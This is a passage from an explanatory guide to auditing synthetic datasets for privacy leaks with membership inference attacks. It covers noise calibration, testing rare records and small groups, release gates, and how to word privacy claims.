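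*Attack-Aware Noise Calibration for Differential Privacy* (Kulynych, Gomez and colleagues, 2024) describes how to set the noise directly from a limit on attack success. The publisher decides, for example, that no attacker should identify more than 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate, and a program finds the least noise that guarantees this. The method skips ε because a single pair of ε and δ describes the effect of noise only loosely.

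The difference can be large even for a single release with normally distributed noise. The noise that just meets the 5% target gives an ε of about 2.8 when δ is 0.00001. The standard conversion from that ε allows attack success of 16%. A publisher that relied on the conversion would have to lower ε to about 1.6, which takes about 65% more noise than the target requires. In Kulynych and colleagues' experiments, direct calibration cut the noise by up to half. For a language model trained to classify film reviews, this raised accuracy by 18 percentage points at the same level of risk. They tested predictive models, so the gain for synthetic data could differ.

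Kulynych and colleagues warn against calibrating noise to the attacker's overall advantage, even though this can cut the noise by a factor of up to 3.5. With an advantage limit of 0.5, an attacker could in the worst case identify 30 percentage points more members at a 10% false-positive rate than under standard calibration. Limiting true positives at a low false-positive rate avoids this problem. Kulynych and colleagues don't say what that limit should be, so the publisher still has to choose it, but the choice concerns a risk that patients and managers can understand.

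A target of this kind limits every possible attack. Raising ε until DOMIAS starts to succeed is a much weaker method. Applied to Zuo and colleagues' results, it would have led the publisher to add no noise.

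## How to check rare records and small groups

An attack score averaged over a whole table can look safe even when an attacker can identify every member of a small group. A publisher should therefore repeat the attack within each group that is large enough for a reliable test, and attack the most isolated records one at a time. The publisher has to protect smaller groups in another way or leave them out.

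### Why generators overfit where data are sparse

A generator learns from its training table how common each kind of record is, and this estimate is least reliable where records are few. Suppose a table is expected to contain about 400 patients of a common kind and one of a rare kind. By chance, the actual counts will typically be off by 20 (5%) and one (100%). A generator that reproduces the table's frequencies therefore reveals almost nothing about any patient of the common kind, but whether it produces the rare kind at all may depend on one person's record.

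Van Breugel and colleagues tested this on their private heart-failure table, with TVAE as the generator. A two-dimensional map of the patients showed one clearly separate cluster, patients who took angiotensin II receptor blockers, a blood-pressure medicine. Over eight runs, DOMIAS was significantly more accurate on this group than on patients overall. Of the five older attacks, only the version of GAN-Leaks that uses reference data detected the group's higher risk. Most of the others made the group look safer than average because they rely on the synthetic density alone.

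This was one group, and it stood out on the map because its members differed from everyone else. An equally small group whose members resemble other patients would probably face less extra risk. The publisher should therefore check how isolated people are as well as each group's size.

### Which records to attack

Meeus, Guépin and colleagues (2023), in *Achilles' Heels*, needed between 1.5 and 6 hours to run a shadow-model attack on one record, so attacking all 1,000 records in a small table could take 250 days. They suggest ranking the records by their average distance to their five nearest neighbours in the real data:

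V(x) = (d₁ + d₂ + d₃ + d₄ + d₅) / 5

The publisher then attacks the records with the highest V. This method was tested by attacking ten records picked in each of four ways. The table gives the average AUC.

| How they picked the records | SynthPop, UK census | BayNet, UK census | SynthPop, Adult | BayNet, Adult |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 0.73 | 0.54 | 0.61 | 0.62 |
| A rare or extreme value in one column | 0.80 | 0.64 | 0.70 | 0.70 |
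| Lowest probability if columns were independent | 0.79 | 0.73 | 0.74 | 0.79 |
| Farthest from their neighbours | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 | 0.81 |

With BayNet on the census, testing ten random records would make the release look nearly safe, while testing the ten most isolated ones shows a serious leak. Choosing records by distance works better than the older methods because it uses every column and does not assume that the columns are independent. It can therefore find rare combinations of values that may each be common, such as a 20-year-old widow.

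The ranking changed little when Meeus and colleagues used anywhere from one to 50 neighbours. Their distance measure has a flaw for numeric columns because it is based on the cosine, which compares the proportions between values and ignores their size. A patient at 10% of the range in every numeric column therefore counts as identical to one at 90%. Straight-line distance avoids this problem and did about as well in their tests on the Adult dataset, so it is the better choice for a mostly numeric table.

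Choosing records by distance still misses many vulnerable people. Of the 1,000 Adult records that Yao and colleagues attacked, 200 had an AUC of at least 0.6, so even a perfect choice of 100 records would have missed half of them. A publisher should test some random records as well as the isolated ones. If a fifth of the people in a table are vulnerable, ten random picks have an 89% chance of including at least one.

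### Testing against the actual training table

The usual shadow-model attack measures how well an attacker does across many training sets drawn from the same population. But a person who is unusual in one sample of 1,000 people may closely resemble someone in the next. *Lost in the Averages* (Guépin, Krco and colleagues, 2024) proposes keeping the training table fixed except for the target's record. Half of the evaluation generators are trained on the publisher's actual table, each with a different random seed, and the other half on the same table with the target's record swapped for someone else's.

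The study classed a record as high-risk if its AUC against the fixed table was above 0.8, then counted how many of these records the usual method put at 0.8 or below.

| Generator and table | High-risk records missed | Typical error in AUC |
|---|---|---|
| SynthPop, Adult | 94% | 0.07 |
| BayNet, Adult | 73% | 0.05 |
| SynthPop, UK census | 94% | 0.14 |
| BayNet, UK census | 67% | 0.04 |

The share of records missed overstates the problem, because a record that scores 0.81 by one method and 0.79 by the other counts as a miss. The size of the errors is more informative. For SynthPop on Adult, the usual method was off by more than 0.1 for 15% of the records and by as much as 0.26 for some, which can make a clear leak look acceptable.

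Guépin and colleagues also give theoretical and experimental evidence that the usual score is an average of the scores for individual training tables. That average is reasonable for studying a generator in general, but a publisher about to release one dataset should use the fixed table. The fixed table also lets the publisher test an attacker who knows every record in it except the target. In their experiment, this knowledge raised the mean AUC from 0.601 to 0.792, while the usual evaluation showed no such gain.

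The people at risk can also change with the generator. Tapre cites LoStracco, Skorburg and Zhang (2026), who found that the most exposed groups in synthetic tables differ from one generator to another and that overall scores don't show this. A publisher that switches generators therefore has to repeat its group tests. The reversal of generator rankings on California Housing, where the attack targeted a single outlier, suggests that the risk to individual records can also depend on the generator.

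### How a pooled score hides a small group

Tapre's measure of a leak makes it possible to calculate what a pooled score can hide. Suppose an attack has a false-positive rate of α. If a share u of the members are fully exposed, the attack catches all of them, and it also flags the remaining members at the rate α. The true-positive rate is then

TPR = u + (1 − u) · α

Solving for u gives the leak:

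u = (TPR − α) / (1 − α)

An attack that catches 6% of members at a 1% false-positive rate therefore indicates a leak of 5.1%.

Now divide the training table into groups, where group k holds a share g_k of the records and has a leak of u_k. If the attack uses the same cut-off for everyone, the pooled leak is the weighted average

u_pooled = Σ g_k · u_k

If a group making up a share g of the table is fully exposed and nobody else is, the pooled leak is g. A publisher that tolerates a pooled leak of 5% would therefore pass a release that exposes every member of a group making up 3% of the table. That group can never make the release fail by itself, since its own leak would have to exceed 0.05 / 0.03, or 167%.

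An AUC ceiling can miss the exposure of even larger groups. On the known-leak scale, a publisher could completely expose a tenth of the training table and still meet a ceiling of 0.55.

Tapre tested the rule by planting a leak. His bank-marketing table had 24,694 training records, of which 741 belonged to the rare class. He built a release from real records outside the training set and added all 741 rare training records unchanged. A distance attack identified all 741. The leak pooled over all training records was only about 3%, so the release passed at a tolerance of 5%. On a table of hospital visits, the attack identified all 1,678 rare records, and the release again passed the pooled check.

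With a tolerance of 2% or 3%, the pooled distance attack raised an alarm, but a pooled density-ratio attack did not, even at 2%. In a repeat of the hospital test, the density-ratio attack found only 214 to 218 of the roughly 1,678 exposed records. The planted leak consisted of verbatim copies, which suit distance attacks, so this result doesn't mean that they are better in general.

### Whether real generators show this pattern

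Tapre also trained generators on the bank table, using three random seeds for each. A Gaussian copula (a simple statistical model of how columns vary together), CTGAN, TVAE and a differentially private generator similar to MST had average leaks of at most 0.3%, both overall and in the rare class. This is mildly reassuring, but it covers only one table and two attacks, and he trained CTGAN for only 30 passes. TVAE also produced at most two rare-class rows per release, which explains its low score.

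In one release, the pooled check missed a leak in the rare class. The release combined real rows from the common class with rare-class rows that SMOTE interpolated from training records. The attack found an average leak of 16% in the rare class but 0.4% overall, so the pooled check passed at every tolerance and seed. The rule gives almost the same pooled figure, 3% of 16%, or about 0.5%.

Tapre describes this as a common way to rebalance a table before sharing it. However, the low pooled leak implies that the real rows came from outside the training part. A publisher that rebalanced its own table would normally also release real training records of the common class, which a pooled attack would find. The example shows that a pooled attack can miss a partial leak in a small class, but not that this happens often in practice.

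### How many people a group test needs

Testing each group separately avoids the problem of a hidden leak, but small groups give unreliable results. Tapre calculates two minimum sizes. Take a false-positive rate of 1% and a tolerance of 5%. In a group whose leak is exactly at the tolerance, the attack catches each member with probability

0.01 + 0.05 × 0.99 = 0.0595

The chance of catching nobody among n members is 0.9405ⁿ. For this to be at most 5%, n has to be at least

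ln 0.05 / ln 0.9405 = 48.8

A group therefore needs 49 members for a leak of this size to produce at least one hit 95% of the time. But a hit doesn't prove a leak, because the 1% false-positive rate alone produces at least one hit about 39% of the time in a group of 49 with no leak.

A useful test also has to pass groups that don't leak. Tapre passes a group only if the upper 95% confidence limit on its true-positive rate is no more than 5.95%. With 151 members, this allows up to three hits, and a group that doesn't leak passes about 93% of the time. With 152 members, it allows up to four, and the pass rate rises to about 98%. The rate stays above 95% for all larger groups, so the minimum group size is 152 members.

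| Tolerated leak | Members needed to detect a leak | Members needed for a clean group to pass |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 100 | 566 |
| 3% | 74 | 296 |
| 5% | 49 | 152 |

These figures hold only if the true false-positive rate is 1%. Tapre requires at least 100 non-members to set the cut-off, but with so few the true rate could easily be 3%. A clean group of 152 would then pass only about half the time, so 100 non-members is a bare minimum.

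The size of the holdout often limits tests on small groups more than the size of the training set does. The hospital in the earlier example trains on 16,000 patients and holds out 2,000, so a group that makes up 4% of its patients has 640 people in the training set but only 80 in the holdout. Every group under 5% has fewer than 100 people in the holdout, and a pooled test with a 5% tolerance can miss such a group completely. The hospital can hold out a larger share of its small groups, but then it trains on fewer people from them. It can also combine results from several random splits, although this tests the generator rather than one particular release.

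Testing an attack that guesses an attribute requires far more people, because guesses are often right even when nothing leaks. If an attacker guesses correctly for 38% of people outside the training data, a test with a 5% tolerance needs about 5,300 people from the training data and another 5,300 from outside it.

### Three release gates that rejected clean data

A release gate is a program that approves or blocks a synthetic dataset. Tapre designed three gates, each of which ran several attacks, scored the groups separately and blocked the release if the worst score was too low. All three blocked every planted leak, but they also failed to approve clean releases, which were made of real records unconnected to the training data.

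| Gate | Test | Result on clean data | Main causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Three splits of the bank table, three tolerances | Passed 0 of 9 | Wide confidence limits for small groups and attribute guessing |
| Second | The same splits | 6 to 14 checks unresolved on each | Groups below the minimum size |
| Third | Five new splits of two tables | Passed 0 of 5 at every tolerance | An impossible coverage rule, tiny leftover groups, too many checks |

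The first gate blocked one clean release because the upper confidence limit on the leak in one age band was 9.6%, although the measured leak there was zero. The second gate had few false alarms, but its results for small groups were inconclusive, and an automatic gate cannot approve a release with inconclusive results.

The coverage rule in the third gate was a design error. It required 80% of holdout records to be covered, meaning that the nearest released record was at least as close as the nearest other holdout record. On the bank table, the release had half as many records as the holdout, so even a perfect release would cover only about a third of the holdout records.

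The third gate also ran between 52 and 102 checks on each release. If each check passes clean data 95% of the time and the checks are independent, clean data will pass all 52 about 7% of the time. Tapre later ran 54 checks on 50 clean releases. A gate that blocked a release on any statistically significant sign of a leak passed only 13. With the Holm correction, which requires stronger evidence when there are many checks, it passed 47.

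A gate can instead require every group's upper confidence limit to be within the tolerance. This version passed 46 of the 50 releases at a tolerance of 5%, but only 2 of them at a tolerance of 2%. Tapre reports separately that two checks with fewer than 100 holdout records blocked every release. Group testing therefore seems workable at 5% if there is a separate rule for groups that are too small. Nobody has yet shown that a complete gate of this kind works on new data.

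Tapre has a commercial interest in the subject. He founded Fahrenheit Research, which is developing a synthetic data product with a release gate, and the masking rule supports the case for such a product. Anyone can check the rule and the minimum sizes by recomputing them from the formulas, and he has published scripts that do so. The code for the three gates is private, so outsiders cannot check those results the same way.

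### Telling a leak from a coincidence

When a rare value in synthetic data belongs to exactly one real person, the generator may have leaked it or produced it by chance. In *Phantoms and Disclosures*, Amin, Das and colleagues (2026) measure how often such chance matches occur in synthetic text. They randomly assign each person to the training or holdout part, list the details that only one person has, such as a phone number, and count how many appear in the synthetic text. Matches with people in the holdout must be coincidences, which they call phantom disclosures.

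| Synthetic text | Matches with training people | Matches with holdout people | Significant leak? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Financial documents, fine-tuned model | 492 | 271 | Yes |
| The same, with differential privacy (ε = 10) | 15 | 11 | No |
| Financial documents, rewritten by a language model | 17 | 14 | No |
| Postings, rewritten by a language model | 116 | 5 | Yes |

If the generator learned nothing about individuals, each match would be equally likely to fall on either side. The test checks whether the training side has more matches than chance can explain, taking into account that one person may produce several matches.

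Amin and colleagues count 271 of the 763 matches from the fine-tuned model (36%) as coincidences, but the true share is probably about twice that. The two parts were the same size, so about 271 of the training matches should also be coincidences. That leaves roughly 221 due to the training data.

The same test would suit rare values in a table, such as a native country that only one person has. It also makes good use of limited data by pooling rare records from every group instead of testing each group separately. If the training and holdout sets differ in size, the publisher has to scale the counts. With 16,000 training patients and 2,000 in the holdout, 12 holdout matches imply about 96 coincidental matches among the training patients, so 100 training matches would be no evidence of a leak.

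A clean result covers only the details the publisher searched for. Amin and colleagues found no matching personal identifiers in rewritten newspaper comments, but an attack that compared the meaning of whole comments had an AUC of 0.93.

### What to do about groups too small to test

**Artificial records.** The publisher can add records of invented people, known as canaries, to the training data. It creates a few hundred, trains the generator once with a random half of them, and checks whether an attack can tell which half was in the training data. The publisher chooses the number of canaries, so it can create enough to meet the minimum sizes.

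It is hard to make canaries resemble the people they stand for. If a publisher adds 152 similar canaries to a group of 13 real patients, the group is no longer rare, and the generator is less likely to memorise anyone in it. It is better to spread the canaries across the table and make each about as isolated as the real patients, as measured by the five-neighbour distance. The result then applies to isolated records in general, not to those 13 patients in particular. The publisher should also retrain the generator without the canaries before the release, or the synthetic data will partly describe invented people.

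Canary tests can overstate or understate the risk to real records. *The Canary's Echo* (2025) reports AUCs of 0.68 to 0.77 for attacks that use only synthetic text, but Sun, Schlegel and colleagues (2026) note in *Subgroup Membership Inference Audits of Differentially Private Synthetic Text* that each canary appeared 12 to 16 times in the training data, while a real record usually appears once. By contrast, on the rewritten newspaper comments, a canary test had an AUC of only 0.51, while the attack on real comments reached 0.93. The two tests used different attacks, so the canaries explain only part of that gap.

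A single-target attack can test even a group of one, because its precision depends on the number of generators trained, not the number of people. With 100 evaluation generators trained with the person's record and 100 without it, an attack that does no better than guessing will usually have an AUC between 0.42 and 0.58. For a group of 13, the publisher could attack the three or four most isolated members and treat the highest score as a warning for the rest.

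Differential privacy's guarantee applies to every record, however rare. In Meeus and colleagues' tests on PrivBayes, attacks on the most isolated records failed at an ε of 1, showed that some people were at risk at 10, and worked quite well at 100. But the added noise can seriously harm the groups that the publisher wants to protect, since it can make a small group disappear from the synthetic data.

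Sun and colleagues argue that differential privacy also protects unusual people less well in practice. They attacked synthetic versions of clinical notes, patients' posts about drug side effects, financial news and European laws. They found that, under differential privacy, the tenth of records with the highest scores accounted for about 40% of the remaining leak. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the calculation leaves out negative scores. Even if the scores for individual records were pure noise around zero, the top tenth would account for about 44% of the total.

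Noise could also explain their findings that the most exposed records changed from one release to the next and that no feature of a record reliably predicted its risk. These findings are not a good reason to stop choosing records by distance in tables, where the method has clearly worked.

Their direct comparison of unusual and random records is more convincing. Without differential privacy, an attack on the European laws caught 50% of the unusual members and 12% of the random ones at a 5% false-positive rate. In the posts about side effects, with an ε of 4, the attack's AUC was still 0.127 higher for unusual members than for random ones (95% interval 0.02 to 0.24). But at the same false-positive rate, it caught 7% of the unusual members and 3% of the random ones. With differential privacy, unusual records therefore still seem to be at somewhat greater risk than random ones, but in this test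 the risk was low for both.

If the publisher removes a group before training, the generator cannot memorise its members. Users then learn nothing about these people, so the publisher should state whom the data leave out. Removal can also create new outliers. Meeus and colleagues cite research on predictive models in which removing the most vulnerable records made others more vulnerable, but they leave open whether this happens with synthetic data, so the publisher should rank the remaining records again and repeat the attacks. Merging a rare category into a broader one, such as a country into a region, is milder and keeps these people in the data. If the publisher keeps a group that it could not test, it should follow Tapre's advice and report the group as "not assessed" rather than "passed".

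## What a low score justifies when deciding on a release

A low attack score shows only that the attacks the publisher ran, with the data it gave them, found no leak large enough for the test to detect. It doesn't show that the synthetic data are anonymous. Whether that is enough to justify a release depends mostly on how much harm a leak would do and whether the publisher could still limit access if somebody found a better attack.

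### Why a failed attack proves less than a successful one

Privacy depends on the best possible attack, but a publisher can test only the attacks it has. If its strongest attack has an AUC of 0.75 in a sound test, the best possible attack must do at least as well, so the release leaks. If its strongest attack has an AUC of 0.51, the best possible attack could have any AUC between 0.51 and 1. For this reason, van Breugel and colleagues warn publishers not to treat DOMIAS as a certificate of privacy.

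Hafner and Sun point out that a better attack may raise the lower limit on ε that an earlier attack gave. Differential privacy sets an upper limit that also covers attacks nobody has invented yet.

A generator that scores as safe can still be vulnerable to attack. In *The search for better empirical privacy metrics*, Haney, Pujol and Ted report finding a successful attack for every combination of dataset and generator they tried, though open-source privacy packages, run with default options, had very often rated the same generators safe. They also expect a specialist who designs attacks by hand to beat even a good automated suite. The post gives no figures, and one of its authors sells privacy consulting, but its warning is consistent with the failures of distance checks described earlier.

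A failed attack is useful evidence against a leak if the attack would probably have found one. Suppose a hospital thinks there is a 50% chance that its generator leaks as much as a release that copies one in ten training rows. Its test detects such leaks 80% of the time and raises a false alarm 5% of the time. If the test finds nothing, the chance of such a leak falls to 17%. If the test detected only 20% of such leaks, with the same false alarm rate, the chance would fall only to 46%. The publisher can estimate the detection rate by planting a known leak, as described earlier, but the estimate applies only to that kind of leak.

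### A leak that one attack missed

*Auditing the Privacy of Synthetic Gene Expression Data* (Tucker, Wang and colleagues, 2026) attacked synthetic records of gene activity in tumours. The real data contained the activity of 978 genes for 4,323 patients across ten types of cancer. The generator was a conditional variational autoencoder, a neural network related to TVAE, with no differential privacy.

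| Attack | AUC | Members caught at 1% false positives |
|---|---|---|
| DOMIAS with kernels | 0.483 | 1.3% |
| Corrected nearest neighbour | 0.825 | 38% |
| Corrected nearest neighbour, main patterns removed | 0.895 | 60% |

A publisher that ran only this version of DOMIAS would have found no sign of a privacy leak. The program first compressed each patient's 978 values into a few main patterns, which probably discarded the details that revealed which patients were in the training data.

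The best attack finds the 100 patterns that account for about 91% of the variation between patients and subtracts them from every record. These patterns largely reflect the type of cancer, and any competent generator reproduces them whether or not a particular patient was in the training data. The attack then measures distances on what remains, where details copied from one patient are easier to detect.

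The last two rows are not strictly comparable. Tucker and colleagues obtained the 0.825 with shadow generators, averaging over three targets, and the 0.895 from a single random split without shadow generators. They call the 0.895 indicative, and part of the improvement may come from the change of test. That change doesn't affect the gap between DOMIAS and the nearest-neighbour attack, which is much larger.

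The improvement also depended on reference data. For the large cancer dataset, the attacker had 824 separate patients for comparison. A second dataset, of 1,089 breast cancer patients, had no separate reference set, and removing the main patterns left the AUC at 0.717. Public collections of gene data keep growing, so an attack that fails today for lack of reference data may work in a few years, and the publisher can't recall copies already downloaded.

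### Whether resisting membership inference prevents other attacks

In *SoK*, Pêra, Carvalho and colleagues (2026) call membership inference a dominant approach to evaluating privacy in machine learning. One reason for relying on it is that it also seems to cover attribute inference, in which an attacker who knows part of a person's record tries to work out the rest, and reconstruction, in which an attacker tries to rebuild whole records. The argument is that if attackers can't tell whether a record was in the training data, they can't extract its contents.

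This holds in the single-target game. Let p₁ be the chance that an attacker guesses a patient's diagnosis correctly when her record was in the training data, and p₀ the chance when someone else's record took its place. A tester who knows the diagnosis can turn the guess into a membership attack by answering "member" whenever the guess is right. That attack has a true-positive rate of p₁ and a false-positive rate of p₀, so

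p₁ − p₀ ≤ the advantage of the best membership attack against her

The same proof works for reconstruction if success means rebuilding her record to within a set distance. If no membership attack has an advantage above 0.05 against this patient, no attacker can gain more than five percentage points of accuracy from her record. An ε of 0.1 guarantees this limit when δ is zero and ε is defined for replacing one record.

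An increase of five percentage points can still matter. If the diagnosis is one of 1,000 equally likely codes, a guess without her record succeeds 0.1% of the time. With her record, the limit would allow a success rate of 5.1%, which is 51 times as high.

A pooled AUC near 0.5 does not guarantee protection for an individual. The publisher has measured only some attacks, and a stronger one could reveal more. Even for the best possible attack, the pooled advantage limits only the average gain across patients. Suppose a generator exposes the diagnoses of 200 patients out of 16,000, and attackers would otherwise guess 40% of those 200 correctly. The average accuracy over all 16,000 patients rises by only 0.75 percentage points.

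If the table contains a column whose disclosure could do serious harm, the publisher should test attribute inference on it directly. Tapre does this with the leak formula given earlier, using the share of correct guesses for members as the true-positive rate and the share for people outside the training data as the false-positive rate. If an attacker correctly guesses whether someone smokes for 80% of members and 78% of non-members, the leak is only 0.02 / 0.22, or 9%, because most of the attacker's success comes from patterns that hold for everyone.

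### Learning from population patterns

Suppose the synthetic data show that nearly everyone with a certain blood result carries a certain mutation. An insurer could then infer that any applicant with that result probably carries the mutation, even one never treated at the hospital. A membership attack would still score 0.5 if no individual record had affected the pattern.

*A Consensus Privacy Metrics Framework for Synthetic Data* treats inferences of this kind as knowledge rather than a loss of privacy, because the applicant's own record contributed nothing to them. This limit is sensible for a privacy measure, since almost any useful medical finding would otherwise count as a leak. But the insurer may still refuse the applicant. A publisher that expects such uses needs a separate review of harm to groups, however much its attack score improves.

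### The objection that membership is usually harmless

Jebreel, Sánchez and Domingo-Ferrer (2026), in *A Critical Review on the Effectiveness and Privacy Threats of Membership Inference Attacks*, argue that membership inference is a weak threat and that guarding against it makes the data less useful than necessary. If the training data cover a whole population, as a census does, everyone already knows who the members are. If the data are only a sample, somebody else may share the details the attacker knows, so the target can plausibly deny being in the sample. They conclude that an attacker can infer a hidden attribute with certainty only when membership was never secret.

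A membership test can be useful even for releases where membership itself reveals little, such as a random sample of a population register, because a generator that has memorised a household's record may also reveal its income. A statistics office can run the test by leaving a random part of the census out of training.

An attack can cause harm without being certain, however. Jebreel and colleagues require an attack to be correct for at least 95% of the people it flags when 10% of the candidates are members. By the odds rule given earlier, the true-positive rate must then be at least 171 times the false-positive rate. At a 1% false-positive rate, even an attack that caught every member would fall short of this standard. The best attack on the gene data caught 60% of members at that rate, so it would be correct for 87% of the people it flagged, and an insurer could easily act on that.

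Membership can be sensitive in itself, for example when the records come from cancer patients or addiction treatment. Confirming that someone is in the data then reveals sensitive information without the attacker having to infer a hidden column. Deniability is also weak when the attacker knows a combination of hundreds of values that no two people share.

Their cost argument applies better to large models than to generators trained on tables. They cite Recital 26 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which considers the cost and time of the means someone is reasonably likely to use to identify a person. They class any attack that needs two or more extra models as expensive. But as described earlier, 1,200 runs of CTGAN on a small table would take less than six hours. Their review also covers attacks on classifiers, so its finding that realistic attacks are weak may not apply to generators.

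### What thirteen experts recommended

The consensus framework comes from a Delphi study, in which experts rate statements anonymously, see how the group answered and rate them again. Lisa Pilgram, Khaled El Emam and their colleagues invited 20 data privacy specialists, and 13 took part in all three rounds in 2024. The organisers stopped when the answers no longer changed significantly, whether or not the panel agreed, so that nobody had to change their answers to reach a consensus. The panel agreed on ten of the eleven statements and was uncertain about the one on the F1 threshold of 0.2.

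| Subject | Recommendation |
|---|---|
| Membership | Test it when an attacker would learn something new about people from the same population as the training data |
| Attributes | Compare guesses about members with guesses about non-members, and consider how accurate the guesses are |
| Similarity | Do not report privacy with similarity measures alone |
| ε | Do not rely on it unless it is close to zero, and run the same tests on differentially private data |
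| Choice of records | Test all records, not a subset chosen as vulnerable |

The first recommendation would fit a vaccine trial. An opponent of vaccination may know that a neighbour belongs to the population the trial recruited from, but not whether she volunteered. Her participation reveals her attitude to vaccines, and the usual test simulates this situation correctly.

For attribute inference, the panel would call a leak unacceptable only if the attacker's accuracy and the gap in accuracy between members and non-members are both too high. Suppose an attacker identifies a rare disease in 4% of the members who have it and 1% of the non-members who have it. The attacker succeeds four times as often on members but still misses nearly all of them. The panel's rule is reasonable for averages, but it could allow the complete exposure of the few members the attacker does identify, so the publisher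 should check whether the attacker is confident in the correct guesses.

The panel's advice to test all records conflicts with the practice of attacking isolated people first, but the panel is right that nobody can know in advance exactly who is vulnerable. A publisher can run the quick attacks on every record and keep the slow shadow-model attack for the mix of isolated and random patients recommended earlier.

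Attack tests on differentially private data are worthwhile, but they can't replace the upper limit that a small ε provides. Two of the thirteen experts were uncertain about the panel's advice on ε, and the main reservation was that it should ask for small values instead of values close to zero.

The recommendations deserve weight as the judgement of specialists, but voting on a method doesn't show whether it works. The organisers chose the panel for technical knowledge and left out patients' representatives and ethicists. The specialists also differ on how much membership inference matters, since Josep Domingo-Ferrer co-wrote both this framework and the review that describes it as a weak threat.

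### What data protection authorities accept

Zhao, Januszewicz and Jung (2026) write in *Position* that authorities in the EU and the UK do not treat synthetic data as anonymous by default. For the EU, they cite a 2021 report by the European Data Protection Supervisor and a 2024 opinion on AI models by the European Data Protection Board. Both bodies call for assessing, case by case, what someone could still infer about individuals. Jebreel and colleagues write that the UK's Information Commissioner's Office regards membership inference as a possible violation of the confidentiality of training data.

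Zhao and colleagues find that the European frameworks rarely require attack tests, a description of the assumed attacker or a numerical limit on risk. So a publisher can offer an attack score as evidence but has no basis for presenting an AUC below 0.55 as a legal standard of anonymity. Staff from privacy and health regulators in six countries, including the UK, Italy and the United States, commented on the consensus framework, but they did not vote and their comments did not imply endorsement.

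Some American laws are more lenient. Zhao and colleagues cite a 2024 Utah statute as an example of laws that treat synthetic data as non-personal if the data contain no direct identifiers, without requiring a test of what attackers can infer. Such a law may settle the publisher's legal duties in that state, but it doesn't change what an attacker can learn. The European documents date from 2021 and 2024, so a publisher should check for newer guidance before releasing data.

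### How to word a privacy claim

Zhao and colleagues argue that a privacy claim is about what attackers can infer, and that generating artificial records is not evidence for such a claim. They used automatic rules to screen 2024 and 2025 papers from the ICML, NeurIPS and ACL conferences for synthetic data, language about privacy, and any test or guarantee. Only a small minority of the ICML 2025 papers that used synthetic data both discussed privacy and included a formal guarantee or an attack.

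The audit doesn't show how many papers made unsupported claims. Many researchers use synthetic data just to enlarge a training set, and nearly every NeurIPS paper mentions privacy because the conference requires an ethics statement. A survey of seven commercial tools is more relevant to publishers. One tool's vendor cited two security certifications, SOC 2 and ISO 27001, as verification. These certifications cover how a company handles data and don't test whether its synthetic records leak.

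Zhao and colleagues propose that anyone who makes a privacy claim should name the attacker and the inference that the claim covers, state which risks remain, and supply at least one form of evidence. The evidence can be a differential privacy guarantee with its ε, an attack test, or a report of risk by group. This would make claims much easier to check, but a publisher could meet these requirements with one weak attack or an ε of 1,000. The publisher should therefore also report whether its attack detected a planted leak and what limit on attack success its ε implies.

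### Fixing the test before seeing the result

A claim is more credible if the publisher couldn't adjust the test after seeing the result. *AuditLock* (Opoku and Banahene, 2026) describes a procedure for locking a test in advance. Before anyone opens a protected sample of real records, the publisher fixes the intended use, the candidate datasets, the analyses, the acceptable error for each analysis and the schedule. The publisher also names a deliberately bad dataset that has to fail the test.

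Their certificate covers usefulness, not privacy. For each analysis, it compares the error of a model trained on synthetic data with that of a model trained on real data. A dataset passes if

|measured difference| + h ≤ tolerance

where h allows for chance. In the simplest version, with errors scaled between 0 and 1 and a single look at the data,

h = √(2 ln(2GA / α) / n)

for G datasets, A analyses, n protected records and a chance α of any false certificate. With three datasets, four analyses, 2,000 records and an α of 0.05, h is 0.079. No dataset could then pass at a tolerance of 0.05, even with a measured difference of zero. With 16,000 records, h falls to 0.028. Opoku and Banahene also give a version that uses the observed variation, which made h 2.3 to 4.7 times smaller on one census table.

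The publisher should work out in advance whether a perfect generator could pass. Doing so would have shown that the coverage rule in Tapre's third gate was impossible to meet. The publisher should also limit how often anyone consults the protected sample. In a simulation with 400 records, an analyst who saw only averages recovered 84% of a hidden yes-or-no column after 200 queries and all of it after 400. A better method recovered the whole column with little more than half as many queries.

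In two rounds of locked tests, neural and other learned generators passed in one of 18 fits in the first round and on none of 12 tables in the second. The generators used default settings and only 4,000 training rows, and a failure to pass can mean that the test was too small. Opoku and Banahene recorded their plans in a local ledger and timestamped them publicly only after the tests, so outsiders have to trust that the plans didn't change. A publisher can avoid this weakness by filing its plan with an independent body before testing.

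The same approach works for a privacy test. The publisher fixes the attacks, the groups, the false-positive rate and the ceiling in advance, and includes a release with a planted leak that must fail and a clean one that must pass. Even then, Opoku and Banahene leave the release decision to an accountable person, because passing the checks can't show whether the remaining risk is acceptable.

### A worked release decision

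Suppose the hospital from the earlier examples, which trains its generator on the records of 16,000 patients, wants to publish synthetic cancer records for anyone to download. Its plan allows an upper limit of 0.55 on the AUC and 3% on the true-positive rate at a 1% false-positive rate.

The first dataset fails. Its AUC is 0.54, with an interval that reaches 0.565, and the attack identifies 6% of members in the repeated runs. That would be 960 patients, about 800 more than expected from a 1% false-positive rate. The hospital removes 13 patients with a rare tumour, whom it can't test as a group. It then retrains for fewer passes and tests the new dataset on records it hasn't used before.

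| Test of the second dataset (invented figures) | Result |
|---|---|
| AUC of the strongest no-box attack, chosen on separate records | 0.505 (95% interval 0.48 to 0.53) |
| True-positive rate at 1% false positives | 1.2% (0.6% to 2.1%) |
| Shadow-model attack on ten isolated and ten random patients | Highest AUC 0.57, within the range of chance |
| Planted leak of one row in ten | Detected |
| Exact copies of training rows | No more than of holdout rows |

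The second dataset passes, but the test could have missed a small leak. A true-positive rate of 2.1% would mean a leak of 1.1%, or nearly 180 patients, and that is only what this one attack might achieve. The hospital could describe the result like this:

> Seven attacks that used only the synthetic data and reference records did no better than chance at identifying patients in the training data. An attack that targeted 20 patients and used knowledge of the generator type also did no better than chance. These tests could have missed a leak affecting about 1% of patients, and stronger attacks may succeed. The data leave out 13 patients with a rare tumour.

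A low score does not justify calling the data anonymous or certified. A result of 1% also does not justify saying that 99% of patients are safe, because that figure covers only one attack.

Because membership here reveals a cancer diagnosis and the hospital can't withdraw a public file, failed attacks alone don't justify open publication. The hospital should require differential privacy that limits the success of every attack to an agreed level. For example, ensuring that no attack identifies more than 5% of members at a 1% false-positive rate requires an ε of at most 1.6 when δ is zero.

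| Situation | Decision |
|---|---|
| An attack exceeds the ceiling | Do not release; change the generator and test on unused records |
| All attacks fail, and neither membership nor any column could do much harm | Publish with a limited claim |
| All attacks fail, but a leak could cause serious harm | Require differential privacy for open publication |
| Differential privacy makes the data useless | Restrict access to approved researchers |
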